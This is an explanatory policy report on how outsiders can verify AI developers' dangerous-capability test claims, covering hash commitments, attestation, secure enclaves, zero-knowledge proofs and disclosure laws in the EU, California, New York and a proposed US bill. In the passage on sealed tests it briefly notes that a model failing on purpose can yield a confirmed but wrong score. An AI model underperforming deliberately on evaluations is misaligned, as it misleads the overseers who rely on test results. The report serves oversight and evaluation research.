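| Tier | Who sees it | What it includes | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Research question, outline of the method, models tested, a harmless or redacted sample question, main findings, limitations | 200 laboratory questions, a score of 44%, one redacted question |
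| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed analysis, elicitation | The prompts, and which steps of a weapons project the questions represent |
| 3 | The developer and others directly responsible for safety | Specific weaknesses in the model, specialised training data, private test sets | The 200 questions, and any prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards |

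Information reaches a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't do harm. The tier can also change with the results or over time. For example, a developer might publish a weakness after fixing it or after a set period such as 12 months.

The second tier includes details of elicitation, which readers need to judge how much a low score means. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted developers to publish these details, but there was no consensus. As a compromise, it suggests that developers could publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation and the general kinds of tools they used. The tiers reflect the thinking of companies that would have to follow them, so their caution about commercially valuable methods isn't surprising.

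Some of the experts argued that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, the model's answers would give an attacker little help. Outsiders also need the details to judge whether the test was hard enough. By this argument, the developer in the invented case has a weaker excuse for secrecy than one whose model exceeded the danger threshold. Publishing the test questions could still be hazardous, because they might reveal which steps of a weapons project are difficult.

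A developer can often remove the dangerous part of a document and leave the rest. McCaslin and colleagues give a made-up example in which a question asks for a protocol to enhance a pathogen. They black out the pathogen's name, the characteristic to enhance, and the protocol steps in the sample answer, but leave a note that there were four steps, about 600 words long. They also give the question's difficulty, which is about average for the test. A reader learns that the test asks for detailed plans rather than textbook facts, but can't carry out the plan.

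For details that can't be published even in this form, STREAM relies on attestation. The developer must confirm in its report that it gave the specific information to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party must provide a statement about it. The value of the statement depends on what it covers. In the invented case, an institute could write:

> We have received the 200 questions and the answer key.

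This confirms only that the questions exist. A more useful attestation would report some checking:

> We chose 50 questions at random and had two virologists check the answer key. They found three errors. The questions cover laboratory work but not how to obtain materials.

A reader could use the second statement to judge the test, although they would still depend on the institute's competence and independence.

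### Hash commitments

A developer can also prove that it hasn't changed a secret document by using a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code or to find two texts with the same code.

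Suppose the developer in the invented case considers its danger threshold too sensitive to publish, as Anthropic has with some of its biological thresholds. The developer still wants to prove later that it chose the threshold before seeing the score.

1. Before the test, it writes the sentence "The danger threshold is 50%."
2. It runs the sentence through the hash function and gets a code, say 7f3a9c. (This code is invented, and real ones are much longer.)
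3. It publishes the code and keeps the sentence secret.
4. After the test, it shows the sentence to an auditor or the public. Anyone who has the sentence can run it through the same function and compare the codes. If the developer had changed 50% to 40%, the codes would not match.

An outsider could work out the threshold in this version by trying every whole percentage from 0 to 100. Hashing all 101 versions of the sentence would take less than a second and show which one gives 7f3a9c. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to the sentence before hashing it, and reveals the number together with the sentence. With a 128-bit number, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible texts for each threshold, far too many to try. A long technical report hardly needs this protection, because nobody could guess its exact wording.

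A dishonest developer could still publish separate codes for thresholds of 40%, 50% and 60%, and later reveal only the threshold that suits it. To prevent this, readers need a complete list of the developer's codes, including any whose contents it never reveals.

Commitments would also reveal whether a developer had edited randomly chosen transcripts before handing them over. If the developer first publishes a separate code for each of the 200 transcripts, an outsider can choose 40 at random and check that each matches its code. The codes don't show that the transcripts were genuine in the first place.

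A commitment proves only that the text existed by the time the code became public. The text could still be false, trivial or unrepresentative.

### The Claude Mythos Preview claims

Anthropic used hash commitments when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. On flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, it wrote working exploits 181 times, whereas the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. (The test left out some of the browser's usual defences.)

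Outsiders could check some of this immediately. The post described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD that gave attackers complete control of a server. But over 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched, so the researchers withheld the details. For some of these flaws they published 15 hash codes, each for a report on a flaw or a program that exploits one. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. Documents on any flaw reported by 7 April were therefore due by 20 August.

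Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the hashed files "could be empty" for all a reader knows. They say they rely on the difficulty of working backwards from a code, which keeps the flaws secret. Whether Anthropic could have prepared two documents with the same code matters more to readers who distrust the company. With the 224-bit function it used, that would take about 2¹¹² attempts by publicly known methods, which is far beyond any computer.

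Anthropic has since started a public ledger of commitments. Anthropic (2026) reports the following figures for 2 November, which cover flaws found by all its Claude models:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |
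| Hash codes in the ledger | 7,349 |

The 94.2% figure can't be applied to the whole list, because Anthropic prioritizes the flaws that seem most serious. It also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without having the outside firms check them, and warns that these reports may include false alarms.

Each flaw's entry in the ledger starts with only a code and a date. Anthropic adds how serious the flaw is after telling the maintainer, and names the software when the secrecy period ends. Withdrawn entries stay in the ledger, so Anthropic can't quietly drop a finding that turns out to be wrong. But the date comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day it computed or published the code. An outsider needs an independently saved copy of the page to prove when a code appeared.

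By November, about 95 of the flaws had public entries in the CVE system, the standard catalogue of software flaws. Some resemble flaws that Carlini and colleagues kept secret in April. They had committed to a document about a flaw in an unnamed "memory-safe" program for running virtual machines. The flaw let a guest system write to memory outside its limits. The catalogue now includes a flaw of this kind in Firecracker, a program that fits the description. It also includes flaws in FreeBSD that let an ordinary user gain full control, another subject of the April commitments.

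However, a resemblance doesn't prove a match. To match an April code, an outsider needs the exact document that Anthropic hashed, not just a catalogue entry with a one-line title. No one can look up the April codes in the ledger either, because Anthropic used a different version of the hash function there. The dashboard counts patches and catalogue entries, but not the commitments that outsiders have opened and matched.

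For most purposes, patches are better evidence than matched codes. A patch usually means that a maintainer outside Anthropic accepted that the flaw was real. A matched code also proves when Anthropic had the document, but it doesn't show whether a model or a person found the flaw, or how many failed attempts came first.

Critics mostly objected to these gaps. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes one who thought the announcement "smells overhyped". The critic didn't doubt some of the results, but complained that outsiders couldn't test the model and that people's role was unclear.

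Others had better access. AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models in simulated attacks with many steps. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about the two abilities that Anthropic had claimed:

- **Exploiting known flaws.** Epoch AI combined about 15 tests and found that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It considered this a clear advance.
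- **Finding new flaws.** In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase could have come from more searching rather than a better model.

There was also evidence that earlier tools were already good at finding flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, but that the model probably raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

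The dispute was about how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at the same cost. Opening every one of the April commitments wouldn't have settled it, because a collection of Mythos Preview's successes, even if all of them are genuine, doesn't show the size of that difference.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Evaluators, like model owners, have information they want to keep private. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) describe a privacy problem that arises when an evaluator needs information the model's owner wants to keep private. The owner may also need information the evaluator wants to keep private. When both happen, they call it a *mutual* privacy problem.

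Suppose an evaluator writes 200 new questions to test a model. The evaluator wants to know exactly which version it is testing and may want to look inside it, which could reveal the developer's trade secrets. The developer wants assurance that the evaluator isn't misusing a version without safeguards, so it may want to monitor the evaluator's work. But the developer would then see the questions and could train its next model on them.

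Evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's servers and have to trust the developer not to record them. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, therefore ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that would let a developer prove it isn't recording questions.

They discuss three kinds of solution. The simplest is a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. However, the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

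A secure enclave replaces much of that trust with hardware. It is a sealed part of a computer chip that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to look inside. A test could work like this:

1. The developer and evaluator agree on a program that runs the model on the questions and releases only the score.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed certificate identifying it. Both sides check the certificate.
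3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the test, and the enclave signs the score.

A reader learns that the agreed program produced a score of, say, 44% from these weights and questions. They have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the program.

Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration, run by Trask and colleagues in 2024, that hid the model's weights from the evaluator but revealed its architecture. It could also run only fixed sets of questions. Exploratory tests, in which an evaluator reads each answer before choosing the next question, are harder to fit into a program that both sides have approved in advance.

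The third solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing why. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights. It then runs the test on its own computers and produces a proof that the committed weights gave these answers to the test questions. A reader can check the proof without the weights or a special chip. Producing the proof takes much more computing than running the test, which is a serious obstacle for large models. The two proposals for AI audits that Bucknall and colleagues discuss also assume that the developer can see the whole audit, so they protect the weights but not the evaluator's secrets.

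| Method | Who sees the weights | Who sees the questions | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test through the developer's servers | The developer | The evaluator, and the developer if it records them | That the developer ran the right model |
| Neutral intermediary | The developer, and the intermediary if necessary | The evaluator and the intermediary | The intermediary |
| Secure enclave | The developer | The evaluator | The chip and the agreed program |
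| Zero-knowledge proof, as proposed so far | The developer | The developer and the evaluator | The mathematics and the proof software |

A less technical option is to test at the developer's offices. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred this but considered it unfeasible at the time. Some developers did arrange it for the embedded evaluations of 2026, although an evaluator working on the developer's computers may find it harder to keep its own questions secret.

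Some people object that evaluators are less effective when they keep their work secret from developers. Anthropic said after METR's predecessor tested one of its models in 2023 that it could have helped the testers find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can give evaluators more access and information without watching what they do with it. Evaluators may then waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but the researchers think greater independence may be worth the lost time.

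None of these techniques can fix a bad test. An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof, like an exact rerun, can confirm a score that is wrong because the answer key has errors, the prompt is poor or the model fails on purpose.

A sealed test can even make such faults harder to find. If the program releases only a score, nobody can read the transcripts and notice that the model refused 22 questions. The parties could have the program count refusals, but it would still miss any problem they hadn't thought of in advance. They could also let the evaluator's scientists read and grade the answers, but the enclave's signature would then cover the answers but not the grades.

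The score also has to belong to the model the developer sells. A developer could load an older, weaker model into the enclave, and the result would still appear valid. To rule this out, it would have to publish a cryptographic commitment to the tested model's weights and show that the model it sells has the same weights. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that cryptography may eventually provide this guarantee. Until then, an identification number for each version would help evaluators compare tests, provided the developer used it honestly.

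### Google's zero-knowledge proof

In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof for a result that was dangerous to publish in full. Its researchers had found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies and many other systems. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the company wanted others to be able to check the finding without giving attackers a "roadmap". Google therefore kept the design of the quantum circuit secret and published a proof that it had such a circuit.

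The proof was narrower than the headline claim. According to Symbolic Software (2026), it showed that Google had a circuit of the stated size that correctly performed one operation, adding two points on the curve, for 9,024 pseudo-random inputs. The inputs came from a method called Fiat–Shamir, which makes it hard for the prover to pick convenient ones.

A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would have almost no chance of passing all 9,024 tests, but one that failed on 0.01% would pass them all about 41% of the time. The proof is therefore good evidence that the circuit nearly always works, but not that it always does. It also can't establish how long an attack would take, because Google's estimate of as little as nine minutes depends on how fast future quantum computers will be.

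Two weeks later Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a convincing but false proof of an even better circuit. The security company had produced it by exploiting errors in Google's proof software. Google fixed the software, and Trail of Bits says the scientific claims were unaffected. But anyone relying on the original software would have accepted the forgery, so people need to check the code behind a proof as carefully as the result.

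*Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that other people had reproduced and improved the hidden circuits by June. Craig Gidney, one of the researchers on the Google paper, writes that the team hadn't expected the secrecy to "survive the year". Circuits for breaking this kind of cryptography share parts, such as multipliers, with many other quantum circuits, so keeping one design secret also means keeping improvements to those parts secret. A two-month delay may still help if defenders can act in that time, but replacing the internet's cryptography takes years.

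### The December 2026 statement on cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They gave almost no supporting detail, withholding their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

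Governments had already confirmed part of this. On 2 December, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography "currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels.

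This is a kind of attestation, and it makes it very unlikely that the discovery was fabricated. Both companies are also replacing their own cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned, which would be an expensive step to take if the story were false. But the confirmations aren't fully independent, because the British agency got its information from the Americans. Whitehouse called the discovery valid but didn't explain who had checked the mathematics or how, and he declined to say which algorithms it affected.

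Outsiders therefore have good reason to believe that the weaknesses exist but can't judge how serious they are. A weakness could let an attacker break a system in an afternoon, or it could make an infeasible calculation only slightly easier. The American guidance gives some hints about severity. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods, including some widely used by websites and cryptocurrencies. But the government had never approved those methods for such networks, and the NSA doesn't say in the guidance that anyone has broken them. The NSA also suggests that a larger version of RSA, a common encryption method, could serve as a stopgap.

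Anthropic had published four papers on a different kind of cryptography days earlier, on 30 November. Rumours had circulated for two weeks, including false claims that an AI had broken RSA. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that once cryptographers could read the papers, they established within a day that there was no immediate threat. The attack would have needed more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Nobody could make such a correction for the secret findings, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings "rattled markets".

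The companies could have offered more evidence without publishing their methods, depending on what they had found. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post about the company's earlier discoveries, explains that a complete break is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code to see whether it recovers secret keys. If the code is too dangerous to share, outsiders could give the company a new problem to solve, such as an encrypted message. A company can't demonstrate a modest speed-up this way if the attack remains impractical. A computer-checked proof can help in that case, although an expert still has to read the theorem, as Szeider did for the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

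A puzzle or a zero-knowledge proof would also reveal which algorithm was weak. Google was willing to name its target, but Anthropic and OpenAI were not, and a skilled attacker with a good model might need only a clue about where to look. The statement didn't include a hash of each company's findings, which would have let readers confirm later that neither company had changed its account, without revealing anything.

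People have to act on official advice that they can't check. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new cryptography. The British agency kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should move their most important systems by the end of 2030. The advice may differ because the agencies had different systems in mind, but outsiders can't tell whether they also disagree about the danger.

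## What must developers disclose under current laws and codes?

Governments can make developers disclose more than they would choose to. In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out in detail how developers can comply. In the United States, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Congress has not passed, would add federal rules.

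| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A summary of the model report, where needed to manage the risk | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | The same as in California | Information on risk assessments and results; redacted reports by licensed verifiers |
| What the government gets | Methods, results and sample transcripts | Summaries of risks from models used inside the company | The same as in California | Unredacted reports, and supporting material on request |
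| Who can rerun tests | The Commission and selected evaluators | Nobody has a right to | Nobody has a right to | Licensed verifiers, if they need to for their assessment |
| What developers may withhold from the public | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details | The same as in California | Much the same, plus details of how they prevent risks |
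| Maximum fine for a false statement | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the Commission | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day |

None of these laws requires developers to publish per-task results. All of them apply only to companies that train very large models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only builds products on someone else's model has no disclosure duties under the New York law.

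### The European Union

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, document the tests and give the documentation to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, on request. The Code's chapter on safety and security requires a developer that signs it to send the AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must include all test results relevant to the main risks and describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation. The developer may redact the version it sends to the AI Office only where national security law requires it.

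The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. If the model in the invented case refused 22 of the 200 questions, five random transcripts would have a 44% chance of including at least one refusal, and 40 transcripts would have a chance of over 99%. The AI Office will often need to ask for more than five to find faults of this kind.

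Developers have to tell the public much less. They must publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the summary need only describe the results at a high level. The developer in the invented case could give the AI Office its full method and still tell the public little more than that the model was below the danger threshold.

The Code lets some outsiders test models. Before release, developers must normally have independent evaluators test the model with "appropriate" access, which could mean anything from AL1 to AL3. Developers can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched and found nobody qualified. After release, they must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators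 who test responsibly, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

This is close to the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024, but it covers only evaluators the developer accepts. Developers write the selection criteria, and the Code doesn't specify how many evaluators are enough. Accepted evaluators also have no right to the developer's own test questions, so they may have to write new ones.

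Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act but can propose its own way of doing so. Under the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The Act has no equivalent rule for misleading public summaries.

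### California and New York

The two state laws have nearly the same disclosure rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that New York borrowed California's language on transparency reports. Before releasing a new model, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. Neither law specifies how detailed a summary has to be. In the invented case, this might be enough:

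> We assessed whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It was below our danger threshold. No outside evaluators took part.

So the laws require developers to disclose little more than their conclusions. Large developers usually publish far more, and both laws let them comply by publishing an ordinary model report.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the redacted text for five years. These rules are sensible but may have little effect on how much developers disclose about test results. A developer that has to publish only a summary can leave out an awkward detail, and probably does not have to explain the omission as a redaction.

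Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. This exception probably protects a developer that misreads an ambiguous result, but it does not protect one that knowingly hides a flag. Only the state's attorney general can sue under these rules. The ban also covers smaller developers of very large models, but the fines apply only to developers above the revenue limit.

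For a company of that size, a first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Under the EU's rules, a company with turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. Fines as small as those in the state laws would do little to deter a developer that could gain hundreds of millions of dollars by hiding a result, although a lawsuit could also damage its reputation.

Neither state requires a public report on a model that only the developer's own staff use. The developer must instead send a state office a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from such use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

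### New York's lost replication clause

New York's RAISE bill would originally have required much better records. Under a 2025 print on the New York State Senate's website, a large developer would have had to record its tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and keep these records for as long as it offered the model and for five years afterwards. The clause was still in the version that the legislature passed in June 2025.

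The final law drops the duty to keep records detailed enough for replication. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the 2025 article and replaces it. The remaining five-year rule covers only information that a developer has redacted from a published document.

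Even the original clause would not have let outsiders rerun a test, because developers had to keep the records but did not have to publish them, and the bill gave third parties no right to see them. The 2025 print also required an annual independent audit and gave the auditor access to unredacted material where necessary, so an auditor could have checked whether the records were good enough.

Still, the clause would have been useful. If a model caused harm two years after release, investigators could have found out exactly how the developer had tested it. The records would also have made it harder for a developer to change its account of the tests, and an employee who suspected deceit would have known what evidence to look for. Careful developers already keep most of this material, so the requirement would probably have added little work.

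The main argument for the amendment is consistency. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that lawmakers replaced much of the original text with language similar to California's, so developers can largely use one report for both states. Detailed records of biological or hacking tests would also be dangerous if someone stole them. "Sufficient detail" is also hard to define, since even with excellent notes, a replication may fail because the developer has withdrawn the model.

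These are better reasons for protecting the records than for not requiring them. A developer would have had to keep one set of records regardless of what other states did, and it already has to store dangerous test questions securely if it wants to reuse them.

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the broader criticism that the law requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but lets developers decide almost entirely for themselves how much to involve them. A developer that gave an evaluator three days with a finished model could comply by describing this accurately.

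New York could still restore the clause without passing another law. The amendment creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. A rule on test records seems to fall within that power, though the office doesn't have to make one.

### The proposed federal verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would give outside organisations a much larger role. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation* (2026) lists it as under deliberation. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

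The bill would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. The requirement would cover companies that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The verifier would judge whether the company's safety framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad report.

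The bill would require the developer to give the verifier the unredacted records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work. The developer could impose security rules, but the verifier's report would have to describe any material limit on its access. Apollo Research had to negotiate a similar right for its work at OpenAI, but the bill would make it a legal duty.

The public would get a redacted copy of each report and a summary of its findings. Federal or participating state officials who thought a redaction went too far could ask for a review, in which the government could read the full text. Outside researchers would have no such right, and the reports the government received would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

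Under the bill, the government could order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", which is the nearest equivalent to the clause New York dropped. Verifiers wouldn't have to rerun every test. Officials would receive the results, and the public would see only a redacted version. Developers would also have to publish their own summaries in a machine-readable format to help people verify claims about models. The format would make reports easier to compare but wouldn't add missing detail.

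Developers would choose and hire their own verifiers, as issuers of investments hire credit rating agencies, so a verifier might be too lenient with a client. The bill tries to prevent this with rules on conflicts of interest and licences that can be revoked. A verifier could lose its licence, for example, if it failed to identify that a model it had approved was inadequately protected. But verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from the models they assessed.

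The bill's rule on false statements is narrower than the states' rules in one respect, because it covers only false statements that a developer *knowingly* makes in its transparency report. But the possible fine is much larger. Each day of a violation counts separately, so a false statement left uncorrected for a year could lead to fines of up to $365 million.

### What companies promise in their own frameworks

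Developers also make promises in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria, taken mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means that a framework doesn't mention the subject, and 100% that it meets the highest standard. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores.

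The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These totals reveal almost nothing about replication, because the two criteria on it make up only about 2% of the total weight. The separate scores are more useful:

| Company | Outside replication of capability tests | Outside replication of safeguard tests | Sharing test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% |
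| OpenAI | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| G42 | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 0% | 75% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 10% | 50% |

A company can also earn credit on the replication criteria by having third parties run the tests themselves rather than repeat the company's. Even so, only Anthropic scored above 25% on either criterion. Anthropic scored 90% in the last column, which covers sharing with governments and company boards as well as the public, but it promised the public only summaries. All twelve companies scored zero on another criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

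The researchers scored companies' promises rather than their actions. Google DeepMind publishes test results although its framework didn't commit it to doing so. xAI promised to share its results but released Grok 4 without a model report. The scores are also partly out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework they cover, and several companies have since made the agreements with embedded evaluators. SaferAI, which produced the assessment, had helped G42 write its framework.

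The wording of these promises now matters legally, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined in California and, from January, in New York. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A company that says it "will" let an outside group repeat its tests could plausibly violate its framework by refusing, but hardly if it says only that it "may". The laws therefore give cautious company lawyers a reason to keep the language vague. A legal minimum for test records would reduce this incentive, because a company couldn't avoid the duty by promising less.

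### Is it enough to tell the regulator?

There is a good case for sending the details to a regulator and only a summary to the public. A regulator can read dangerous test questions without helping anyone build a weapon, and can keep them out of later models' training data. It can compare methods that rival companies wouldn't show each other. In the EU, it can demand more transcripts, test the model and fine a developer that misleads it. Most people couldn't do much with 200 answers about failed laboratory experiments.

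But this works only if the regulator has the staff and expertise to find mistakes. The LessWrong post argues that New York's new office lacks that expertise. Many of the faults in published tests came to light because academics, rival evaluators or hobbyists happened to look closely at the data. A small team of officials might have missed them, and nobody else can find such faults if only officials have the data.

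New York's legislators seem to have accepted part of this argument. In the findings at the start of the amendment, the State Senate says that public trust would benefit significantly from access to information, and calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" to both the government and the public. The duties that follow are mandatory but hardly standardised, because they require a summary without specifying its length.

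Readers also need to know which reports the regulator has checked. In the worked case, if a developer hides half of its flags, the chance of danger after a reassuring report is 12%. If a regulator reads one report in five closely enough to expose any hidden flag, the chance falls only to about 11% for readers who don't know which reports it has read. Readers who do know can put the chance at 2.6% for those reports and 12% for the rest.

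A regulator could therefore help outsiders a great deal by publishing which tests it examined, how it examined them and whether it found problems. This would reveal no dangerous details or trade secrets. New York's office could include this information in the annual reports it must send to the governor and legislature from January 2028, but the law doesn't require it to.
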